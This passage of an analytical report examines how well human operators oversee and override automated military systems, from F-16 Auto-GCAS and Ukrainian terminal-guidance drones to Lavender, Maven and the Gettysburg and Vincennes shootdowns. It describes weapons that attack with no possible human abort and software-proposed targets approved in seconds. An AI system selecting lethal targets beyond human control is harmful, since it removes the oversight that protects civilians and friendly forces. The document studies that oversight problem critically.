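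Pilots seem to like the system, even though laboratory findings on false alarms suggest that they would learn to ignore or disable it. The most likely explanation is that nuisance activations are rare for each pilot and cause little disruption. A pilot flying 200 hours a year would have one about every 20 months, and it would spoil an attack run or a few seconds of manoeuvring. One test pilot told Jaros that unwanted fly-ups were "easily paddled off", meaning cancelled with a paddle switch on the control stick.

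Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, and for some saves the evidence is very strong. In May 2016 a student lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g at about 17,000 feet. The instructor, flying another aircraft, called for a recovery three times in about four seconds. As the third call went out, Auto-GCAS began its pull-up at 8,760 feet, with the aircraft diving at 652 knots. The student woke during the manoeuvre and pulled harder. The instructor learned only from the cockpit recording whether the student or the software had recovered the aircraft.

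By the definitions used here, the student's pull was an intervention but not an override, because it added to what the system was already doing. Two cases near the Nevada Test and Training Range were similar. The Air Force Safety Center, quoted by Futurism, said both pilots woke and helped with the recovery, but too late to have saved themselves alone. A log that recorded only "pilot input during recovery" would group these cases with those in which pilots cancelled a nuisance activation.

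The totals also leave out any fitted aircraft that hit the ground anyway, so they can't be used to work out what share of crashes the system prevents. The often-quoted 98 percent figure comes from comparing the system's design with past accidents. According to Shapiro, the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service. It has already saved more lives than that, but not yet as many aircraft.

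New users could fill some of the gaps. Israel plans to fit the system to its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will begin installing it on two types of carrier aircraft. If either service logged activations, overrides and how long the system was switched off, starting with the first flight, it could see how use changes as pilots get used to the system.

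### How far the case applies to weapons

An F-16 pilot who wrongly overrides Auto-GCAS is likely to die, which is a good reason not to override it when it might be right. By contrast, fear for their own lives pushed the Patriot crew to accept the software's mistaken identification of an object coming straight at them as a missile.

The pilot also finds out quickly whether the system was right, because a conscious pilot usually knows where the ground is and can settle most doubts from the recording after landing. Pilots' trust can therefore follow the system's performance fairly closely. By contrast, when Echo Battery fired at a false track in 2003, its screens showed the target destroyed, so the crew's first feedback indicated success.

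A pilot who never checks an Auto-GCAS activation will occasionally lose an attack run or perhaps disturb a formation, but a battery operator in veto mode who never checks will eventually let the software shoot down a friendly aircraft. Too much trust in Auto-GCAS would do harm before any activation, by tempting pilots to fly lower, and an override log would not show this. Koltai and colleagues suggest testing for it in a simulator by comparing how low pilots fly with and without the warning marks.

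The system also acts too rarely to form the habits that matter most for weapons. With about 12 saves in 12 years across more than 600 aircraft, most pilots will never need it and will judge it largely by recordings and other pilots' stories. By contrast, a battery crew in a heavy raid might accept 40 correct proposals in an hour before a wrong one appears.

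## Drones and targeting software in combat

An F-16 pilot can cancel an automatic pull-up with a switch on the control stick. A drone pilot's commands travel by radio, so an enemy can jam them and prevent an override in the middle of an attack. People who approve targets proposed by software can always refuse, but they may have only seconds to find a reason.

### An attack with terminal guidance

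Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last part of its attack. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a Ukrainian strike on a building in the occupied village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone team seemed to be hiding. Jamming had already stopped two attempts with ordinary drones. For the third, a pilot called Lipa and a navigator called Bober flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by former Google head Eric Schmidt.

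Bober compared the drone's video with a digital map and agreed that they had found the right building. Lipa locked the drone onto it and flicked a switch that handed control to the software. The connection dropped during the dive, but the drone kept going and exploded against an outside wall. It was unclear whether the explosion had harmed anyone.

The attack began in approval mode, because the drone would not have dived unless Lipa had flicked the switch. If Lipa could still call off the dive while the connection lasted, the attack was then in veto mode. After the connection dropped, nobody was supervising the drone. No commander ordered that change, and Lipa was as alert as before. A second drone was filming the building, so the crew could have seen a civilian walk up to the wall but could not have stopped the attack.

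Jamming ends an ordinary drone's attack, but a drone with terminal guidance continues to its target. Breaking Defense reported in 2025 that most drones in the war need a pilot at the controls all the way to the target and crash if they lose their signal. Jamming therefore also stops an ordinary drone in the rare case where the pilot has picked the wrong target, while a drone with terminal guidance would carry on with the attack.

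How long the drone flies alone depends partly on how far away the pilot can lock it onto a target. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, makes a module called Underdog that adds terminal guidance to other manufacturers' drones. Early versions worked from 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the range was 2,000 metres. At 70 miles per hour, about the top speed of a small attack quadcopter, a drone covers those distances in 13 and 64 seconds. If the link holds, the longer range gives the pilot more time to notice a mistake and call off the attack. But if jamming cuts the link straight after lock-on at 2,000 metres, the drone flies unsupervised for about a minute, long enough for someone 80 metres away to walk into its path.

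The effect on override rates is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the share of wrong attacks in which the operator can still intervene once the error becomes visible, and *v* the share of those that the operator stops. The overall catch rate, *h*, is then:

h = a·v

Suppose a crew stops 80 percent of wrong attacks on a test range where the link never fails. In combat, jamming cuts the link too early in 70 percent of cases, so *a* is 30 percent. The crew now stops only 24 percent of wrong attacks, although it is just as vigilant as it was on the range. If the log didn't include the state of the link, the drop would look exactly like complacency. Recording when each link failed would let an analyst calculate *v* separately and avoid sending a careful crew for retraining.

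### How common terminal guidance is in Ukraine

Published figures come from a mixture of researchers, soldiers and companies with something to sell.

| Figure | Origin |
|---|---|
| 10,000 drones with AI guidance among nearly 2 million ordered in 2024 | Researcher's count, reported by Breaking Defense |
| More than 1,000 combat flights by Bumblebees by spring 2025 | Maker's pamphlet |
| Direct hits in over 70 percent of Bumblebee attacks with terminal guidance | Maker's pamphlet |
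| More than 50,000 Underdog modules supplied by the end of 2025 | The New York Times, probably from the maker |
| More than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons supplied by X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, by late 2025 | The company's founder |
| More than 100 missions with X-Drone's software in 2025 | One pilot's own count |
| Aborts, changes of target or manual takeovers in combat | No figure found |

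The 2024 count came to about half of one percent of the drones ordered, though the true number may have been higher. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukrainian companies were producing 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year by 2025. FPV drones are small craft that a pilot flies through video goggles. The 80,000 modules and weapons from NORDA and X-Drone would equal 1.8 percent of that output. The estimate is crude because it leaves out every other supplier, may include deliveries from 2024, and counts some long-range drones that are not FPVs.

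The share has probably risen since then. Trench Art reports that FPVs were the first to get AI targeting on a large scale, in 2025, and that longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. But at the end of 2025, drones under full human control were still far more numerous and caused most battlefield wounds. Estimating how often an abort is impossible also requires knowing how often the link fails after lock-on, and a search found no figure for that.

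Soldiers' accounts are more mixed than the manufacturers' marketing. A drone operator told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles moving over uneven ground. An officer who introduces new technology to Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, where Lipa and Bober serve, said such weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. Serhii, a combat pilot in the same brigade, rated the Bumblebee the best of the 15 drones with terminal guidance that he had tested. He said it had at first needed a professional pilot, but a beginner could now fly it. That helps an army short of pilots, but a beginner may be unable to take control manually when the software fails.

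### What the pilot still decides

In most of these systems, a person still picks the target. The Kyiv Independent describes a pilot clicking on a target such as a missile launcher while the video link still works. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that systems with AI typically did not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. Russian practice seems similar, at least for the Tyuvik attack drone. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* cites the drone's developers as saying it strikes autonomously after an operator has chosen the target.

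Software can still influence that choice. The Bumblebee's software draws green squares around possible targets in the video, such as soldiers and vehicles, often before the pilot has noticed them. This saves time, but it could also encourage automation bias, leading the pilot to stop looking outside the squares or to accept one around the wrong vehicle.

The only manual takeovers described in detail happened on a test range. A NORDA test pilot, Janusz, twice locked an unarmed drone onto a moving car, let it dive and took back control just before impact. These takeovers were planned to spare the car, so they were not interventions in the sense used here and do not measure how often a pilot would catch a mistake. They show that a pilot can stop an Underdog attack at the last moment if the link works. The conditions were easy, with daylight, slow speeds, a clear view and only one car. In traffic,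 the lock could perhaps slip to another vehicle, and if the link were lost, nobody could correct it.

The New York Times reports that X-Drone has built quadcopters that can, according to its founder, attack soldiers with or without a human involved in the decision. A remote pilot can abort an attack on a target the software has selected, but only while communications last. If communications fail, the founder said, the drones could hunt for targets without a pilot. It was not clear whether any had done so.

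The Bumblebee's developers may already have the missing abort figures. Several pilots said that the developers logged and analysed data from the drone's combat flights and used the results to update its software. If those logs include the pilots' commands as well as the drones' performance, they could show how often pilots aborted a dive and how many dives continued after the link failed.

An army that wants its pilots to keep the ability to abort an attack can use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. The main obstacle is cost. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while an ordinary radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, about a seventh as much. Russia relies on fibre more heavily than Ukraine does, so the price rise affects it more.

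Lawyers disagree about whether losing the ability to abort an attack is acceptable. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* cites Amanda Musco Eklund's survey of proposed standards, which range from an ability to cancel or suspend attacks to a power to intervene at any moment. A Bumblebee whose link may drop cannot meet the strictest standard, and it meets the weaker ones only while the link lasts.

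### Drones with no link at all

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage said that no pilot had guided it (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone crashed into a wall on its final approach.

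Investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer in the wreckage and learned from its unencrypted code what the developers had trained the drone to attack. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs, but all the other evidence comes from one side in the war. The minicomputer alone would show only that the drone could run targeting software. The lack of antennas is more informative about overrides, because no radio command could have reached the drone after launch, which makes the override rate for such a weapon zero by design.

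Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been removed as defence minister, told Kramer in July that Ukraine had also tested self-targeting systems. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a reported test in which ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets and struck without a human decision. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Small Wars Journal adds that flying without a constant live link has become fairly common in Ukraine, so the new element was allowing the software to choose whom to kill.

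### Several drones for each operator

Ukrainian pilots usually fly attack drones one at a time, and more than 20 minutes can pass between a drone's launch and its final approach. That is slow when many soldiers are advancing at once, so companies are developing ways for one person to manage several drones. Sine Engineering's Pasika system lets a single pilot launch dozens of drones, which fly to a waiting area and hover there without further help.

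In a 2025 training exercise, two teams gathered five drones this way, and pilots were then meant to fly each one to its target by hand. Pasika therefore automates the stage with the fewest hard decisions. But a pilot with several drones waiting overhead no longer has 20 minutes to study the map before the next attack. When the Khartia Brigade carried out a coordinated strike on a Russian howitzer, the drones attacked no more than two minutes apart, although the published account omits the number of pilots.

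The time pressure is much worse if the drones attack unless someone stops them. Suppose one operator watches six such drones, all six pick a target at the same moment, and each waits 10 seconds before diving. If a proper check takes 5 seconds, the operator can check two of the six. An operator who catches 80 percent of the errors in checked attacks will catch about 27 percent of all errors. A second operator would double that rate, but warning the operator about complacency would not help.

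A proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation has the same weakness. The advocacy group wants Congress to guarantee at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. The proposal would let commanders seek waivers and would exclude urgent defensive systems. A 5-second minimum is better than none, but if six drones waited the same 5 seconds, their operator would have less than a second for each. A rule based on the operator's total workload would be harder to write but would better protect human review.

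At least one Ukrainian interceptor, the Octopus, is designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each attack, according to *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief opinion article about the war. The article argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevented. That is plausible where anything in the air is likely to be an enemy drone, but less so near an airfield with friendly aircraft. A search found no figures on how often people supervising interceptors stopped one, or on how errors changed as each person took on more drones.

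Software that finds targets creates a similar load for the people who check its output. Ukraine's Avengers platform analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which people then have to validate. At that rate, a single reviewer working around the clock would have about 50 seconds for each item, while ten on duty at all times would have more than eight minutes. The Cipher Brief warns of exhausted analysts rubber-stamping the results but does not give the number of reviewers, so it is unclear whether they have too little time.

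### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known account of hurried approval comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists the article as part of the record for a US congressional hearing.

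The officers described Lavender as software that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then authorised much wider use of the list, and officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm it was a man, and processing dozens a day.

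A sample of that size gives a fairly precise estimate. If staff checked 300 names and found 270 correct, the 95 percent confidence interval for the software's accuracy would run from about 86 to 93 percent, provided the staff's own judgements were right. The estimate covers only the software's error rate and does not show how often an officer with 20 seconds would notice an error.

Confirming that a target is a man can catch cases where the software has selected a woman, but not cases where it has selected a man with no connection to Hamas. Suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and 5 of those belong to women. A reviewer who checks only the person's sex, without error, will reject those 5 names and miss the other 95. The override rate would be 0.5 percent, which might be mistaken for a sign of excellent software even though 10 percent of the names were wrong.

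If 10 percent of 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The army did not attack everyone Lavender marked, so this figure is not an estimate of deaths. One person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At an hour each, 100 people working 40-hour weeks would need a little over nine weeks. A longer check was therefore possible, but would have required many more analysts or a slower campaign.

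The Israeli military disputed the account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one, and that its information systems are tools to help analysts. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

The two accounts contradict each other about what Lavender did, but conflict less about how targets were checked, because a directive can require an independent examination while officers under pressure carry out a much shorter one. The officers had first-hand experience, and several described similar practices. But there were only six, all anonymous, and their recollections cannot establish how long the average check took across the army. Neither the officers nor the military gave a refusal rate.

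Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky's survey were wary of strikes proposed by software, but this does not necessarily contradict Abraham's sources. Someone could be sceptical in a survey and still approve nearly everything at work, when they had dozens of names to get through each day from a list the army had already endorsed.

Whether 20 seconds is long enough depends on what the reviewer needs to find out. Identifying a tank in clear video might take less time, but deciding whether a named person is a militant, is at home and is near civilians requires much more information. The Lemkin Institute, a genocide-prevention advocacy group, argues that a 20-second assessment cannot amount to meaningful control, because control includes considering how circumstances might change. A longer check would not help much if the reviewer could not see the intelligence behind the recommendation.

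### Maven in the 2026 Iran war

The United States used targeting software on a large scale in its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven, built by the American company Palantir, combines data from many sources and recommends courses of action. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command confirmed that the military used advanced AI and said that humans made the final decisions on targets, according to *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* (The Independent, 2026).

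By that account, Maven's role in the campaign was advisory and a person had to approve every strike. A search found no figures for how many targets Maven proposed, how many people rejected, or how long they spent on each. Cooper's statement establishes who had the authority to refuse, but not whether they had enough time or evidence to use it well.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren, and other counts go as high as 175. The New York Times reported that an ongoing U.S. investigation had found the United States responsible. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*, preliminary findings attributed the strike to outdated intelligence.

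No published inquiry has attributed the Minab strike to Maven. In a letter quoted by Common Dreams, House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. In mid-July, Opinio Juris wrote that the Defense Department had made no official statement on the strike. It also argued that asking only whether an AI system had mistaken the school for a military site was too narrow, because such software is one part of a larger targeting process.

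The reported cause supports that argument. If the intelligence was out of date, even a careful officer who checked the target against it would have approved the strike, whether a person or a program had proposed it. A longer review would have helped only if it included newer information, such as a recent image of the site.

According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably changed a great deal since then, and recognising an object is only one step towards recommending a strike. But if Maven was similarly accurate in Iran, careful reviewers would have had to reject many of its identifications, so a very low refusal rate would suggest that they were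 not checking carefully.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control as AI takes a greater role in identifying targets and leaves less time to intervene. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's witness list, apparently for the same hearing, names researchers and human rights advocates but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the people who could have supplied review times were not there. The warning is a reasonable expert judgement, but it is not a measurement from the Iran campaign.

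Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports on a bipartisan bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after it became law, with an exemption for missile defence. The experiments on cadets and drone operators suggest that giving reviewers their own evidence works better than telling them to be careful. But an out-of-date database could count as a non-AI source, so the rule would also need to cover the age of the evidence. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on rules.

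The Cipher Brief suggests that commanders treat approval rates close to 100 percent under heavy load as a warning and regularly audit how often people overrule the software. Counting overrides would take little effort, because the system could record every answer automatically. As with the missile battery, the audit would also have to recheck a sample of the approved targets.

### The case for speed and autonomy

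Drone crews are important targets. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week, and that evacuating a wounded soldier can take one to three days. A weapon that needs its pilot nearby until impact keeps that pilot in danger. Terminal guidance also wastes fewer drones, so crews go out less often to attack the same target.

An army can get some of that protection while leaving decisions to humans. The New York Times describes a Bumblebee, controlled over the internet, that hit a Russian van from roughly 300 miles away while its pilots sat in Kyiv. But a longer connection has more points where it can fail, so an army that moves its pilots to safety may come to rely more on the software in the last minute.

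Armies have long used weapons they cannot abort after firing. Artillery crews cannot recall a shell, and a shell cannot tell a tank from a bus. Some experts quoted by Kramer argue that armies should eventually have to put AI in their weapons, because a weapon that can examine its target before striking may kill fewer bystanders than one that cannot. The comparison with a shell seems fair for a drone locked onto a gun in a field. It is less reassuring for a drone that searches a city for anything matching a category, because the people who launched it do not know exactly what it will hit.

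Human approval also fails for reasons unrelated to automation. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so he gave permission to fire. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him. He also thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but he opposes letting them decide whom to kill in close ground combat, where soldiers have to judge people's intentions.

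Supporters of autonomy add that people still choose where and when to use these weapons. This was a real check at Borysivka, where two people compared the building with a map before releasing the drone. A commander can also limit a weapon to a stretch of front with no civilians, and jamming cannot undo that decision.

But a working link could have protected the people near the wall in Zaporizhzhia only if the pilot had chosen to turn the drone away. Human operators had chosen the petrol station as the target, and local officials say Russia has deliberately aimed its experimental drones at such civilian sites.

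When a crew expects jamming, the release is probably its last chance to prevent a mistake. To prepare, commanders can have crews practise on video that includes civilian vehicles and friendly troops, and record how often they lock onto the wrong target. They can also require a second person to confirm the target, as Bober did for Lipa. This takes a few seconds and needs no link to the drone once it has started its dive.

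## Judging whether a shootdown was a failure to override

A second person does not always catch a mistake. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two US Navy jets, although its captain had a team of sailors helping him identify aircraft. Such an accident is a failure to override only if a machine made the mistake. If the software is right and the operator misreads the screen, there is nothing to override, and teaching crews to doubt the software could make the next accident more likely.

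### Six questions for an investigator

1. Did the system err? Recorded data should show what the software displayed and whether it matched the aircraft's real height, course and identity. A missing transponder reply is a borderline case, because the software may correctly report that it heard nothing and leave a person to draw the wrong conclusion.
2. What mode was it in? The answer should come from a recorder, because witnesses may say that a crew "fired" in either approval or veto mode. If a person picked the target and fired without a proposal from the software, the mistake was the crew's own.
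3. Could anyone have stopped it? That person needed the authority to refuse, a control that worked and some way to hear from people who knew better.
4. How long did they have? The clock should start when evidence of the mistake reached someone who could act, and end at the last moment when stopping would have worked. The airfield battery's operator had 50 seconds, but if the aircraft turned onto a civilian air route only after 40 of them, the useful time was 10.
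5. Was contrary information visible? It had to be on that person's screen or in their headset at the time. Information on another ship does not count unless somebody passed it on.
6. Had they been trained to act on it? A crew that had practised recognising false tracks and still fired has a different problem from one that had practised only firing quickly.

If the system erred and the operator allowed the launch, the case counts as a missed error, whatever the answers to the other questions. But it is hard to blame an operator who had no time to act, saw no contrary evidence, or had never learned what to do with it, and retraining that person would not remove the cause.

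### How hindsight changes the answers

Hindsight bias makes the signs that an aircraft was friendly look obvious to investigators, who already know that it was. An investigator replays one track, knowing that it matters, while the crew may have been watching twenty. The crew also seems to have had more time to decide than it did, because the investigator can see when the aircraft was first mislabeled and the crew could not.

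In hindsight, it is also hard to see how often the same decision would have been right. Suppose crews meet 100 tracks that look exactly like the fatal one, and 95 are missiles. If they fire at all 100, they will be right 95 times, but an inquiry will examine only the other five. If only 40 were missiles, firing at all 100 would destroy 60 aircraft and deserve much harsher criticism. The investigator therefore also needs to know what else was flying in that airspace.

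One remedy is to replay the recording to crews who do not know the outcome, mixed in with recordings of real attacks. If eight out of ten crews fire, replacing the original operator will not help much, but if only one does, the original crew's decision is harder to justify. As with seeded faults, the new crews will probably be more alert than usual.

Luck also distorts judgements about decisions to fire. *Gettysburg*'s second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Business Insider reports that in February 2024 a German warship mistakenly targeted an American MQ-9 drone, and that its missiles failed to reach the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned. A miss doesn't make the decision to fire any better, so an inquiry should judge that decision as if it had destroyed an aircraft.

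### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was one of the first to carry Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and missiles and guides the ship's own missiles towards them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Aegis worked correctly and that its data showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

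The system therefore did not err, and the shootdown was not a failure to override. The crew had sound information and acted against it. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS *Stark*, the year before. People who expect an attack may interpret an ambiguous display as evidence of one.

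Kahn and colleagues describe the case as a bias against automation. That may be too strong, because they also write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information on the system's display, and a person can misread a screen without distrusting it. The judgement also depends on what the screen showed. If it showed a plain civilian label, the crew ignored or overlooked it. If it showed only a height and a transponder code, the crew had to work out the aircraft's identity under fire, and a clearer display might have saved the airliner. The search did not cover the Navy's 1988 inquiry, where an investigator should look for what the screen showed and how much time the crew had.

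### The Navy's rules and the Army's

Kahn and colleagues compare the functions of Aegis and the Army's Patriot and show that the two systems can do much the same things without a person.

| Function | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identification by hand | An operator labels each track | An operator labels each track |
| Automatic identification | Three sets of rules, which the crew can switch on separately: challenge aircraft by radio, label tracks, remove false tracks | One automatic mode |
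| Approval mode | "Auto SM" | Semi-automatic |
| Veto mode | "Auto-Special" | Automatic |

The services used these settings differently. The Army made veto mode Patriot's default in 2002 and put two soldiers in front of the screens. Navy training and doctrine favour human decisions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors, including officers, help identify a track, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. The separate sets of rules also let a crew automate one task, such as clearing weather clutter from the display, and still label aircraft themselves.

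A 1991 Navy training manual also warns that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which challenges aircraft by radio and reads their replies, may well be malfunctioning. It tells crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not answer. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, it says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A friendly aircraft whose reply never reached the ship would then be in nearly as much danger as the RAF Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003. Current rules may differ from the manual's.

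No public figures show which service's approach is safer. The *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* shootdowns show only that a service can keep people closely involved and still fire at the wrong aircraft.

### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

*Gettysburg* was protecting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea from missiles and drones fired by Yemen's Houthi forces. In the early hours of 22 December, it mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles. Its first missile destroyed a jet whose two crew had just ejected, and its second narrowly missed the other aircraft. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, published soon afterwards, says the ship had better sensors than *Vincennes* and a far more advanced version of Aegis.

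The Navy released its investigation a year later. The equipment had certainly failed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated faults in the IFF equipment and in Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites an account of the investigation in which the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the launches. The radar plane overhead had problems too.

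The two jets therefore appeared as "unknown" instead of friendly. At some point the label changed to cruise missile, but the published accounts do not show whether the software or a sailor changed it, or which mode Aegis was in. The investigators treat the launches as the captain's decision, which suggests, but does not prove, that Aegis was in approval mode or that the crew fired by hand.

It is much clearer that people could have stopped the captain. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the finding that watchstanders across the carrier group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They did not provide what the Navy calls forceful backup, which means speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. The investigators also found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped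 the second shot.

How long people had to intervene depends on the shot. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) places both launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Zulu (universal time). At 11:25 a lawyer on the group's staff noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, an officer overseeing the action, then gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. That delay is damning, but it cannot explain the first launch, and only an order within about the first minute could have prevented the second. The remaining delay left a third Super Hornet, which *Gettysburg* had also targeted, at risk.

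Evidence that the jets were friendly had not reached everyone who needed it. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch had changed while the aircraft were on their way back, and the new operators did not know the IFF equipment was faulty. Some people on the ship believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. TWZ reports calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

The fault mattered so much because it made a track's failure to answer a challenge much weaker evidence that the track was hostile. Suppose an unidentified track is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile, and a missile never answers. If working equipment misses 1 percent of friendly replies, a track that does not answer has about a 1 percent chance of being friendly. If faulty equipment misses half of them, the chance is 33 percent. An operator who thought the equipment was working could therefore have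 reasoned correctly and still greatly underestimated the chance that the track was friendly.

The investigators wrote that the watchstanders had trained and certified in forceful backup, but that the crews' proficiency was deficient. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. An official in the group told investigators that joint training had meant ticking off one event and moving to the next, with no time to repeat what had not worked. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the shortage of joint training among the causes, along with weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group.

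The investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong based on the "totality of information available" to the captain. They also found that he had low awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Judging a captain by everything available invites hindsight, because it can include facts that were on the ship but had not reached him. The investigators' other argument, that he could have understood and reduced the problems with equipment and proficiency beforehand, is fairer because he had time to think before the shooting started.

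By the definitions used here, the *Gettysburg* shootdown was at most partly a failure to override a machine. It was more clearly a failure of people to override their captain, and a log of the software's proposals and the operators' responses would not record that. The Navy has worked on both problems. One senior officer said it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the accident, and another said it had begun 15 training initiatives. The IFF fault also affected other ships.

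### The F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, two days after the American campaign against Iran began, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), "Kuwaiti air defenses" mistakenly shot down the jets during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

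Many people took that to mean a Patriot battery. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* said the general consensus was that a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot was responsible, but noted a Wall Street Journal report that blamed a Kuwaiti fighter. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) quotes the Journal's unnamed American official, who said that one F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles at the jets. A second official said this happened soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* notes that the first official statements did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or from an aircraft.

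A search in early December 2026 found no published result from the investigation. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in late September that it was still unclear why the shooter had misidentified the aircraft, although experts who studied footage thought a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, updated that month, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire.

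According to Janes, three Iranian pilots told state television on 17 June that their low-level raid on an American base had confused the Kuwaitis so much that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15Es. Their account adds little, because the story about the fighter had been public since March and the pilots had an obvious reason to claim credit.

If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, there may have been no automated decision to override. The investigator would ask what the pilot had seen, whether a ground controller had approved the attack, and whether Kuwaiti fighters could read the American jets' identification signals. The investigator would also check how far apart the three launches were, because someone might have had time to stop the attack after the first. If a Patriot fired instead, the investigator would need the battery's engagement mode and the labels it recorded for the jets. Until one version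 is confirmed, it would be premature to count these losses as accidents caused by automation.

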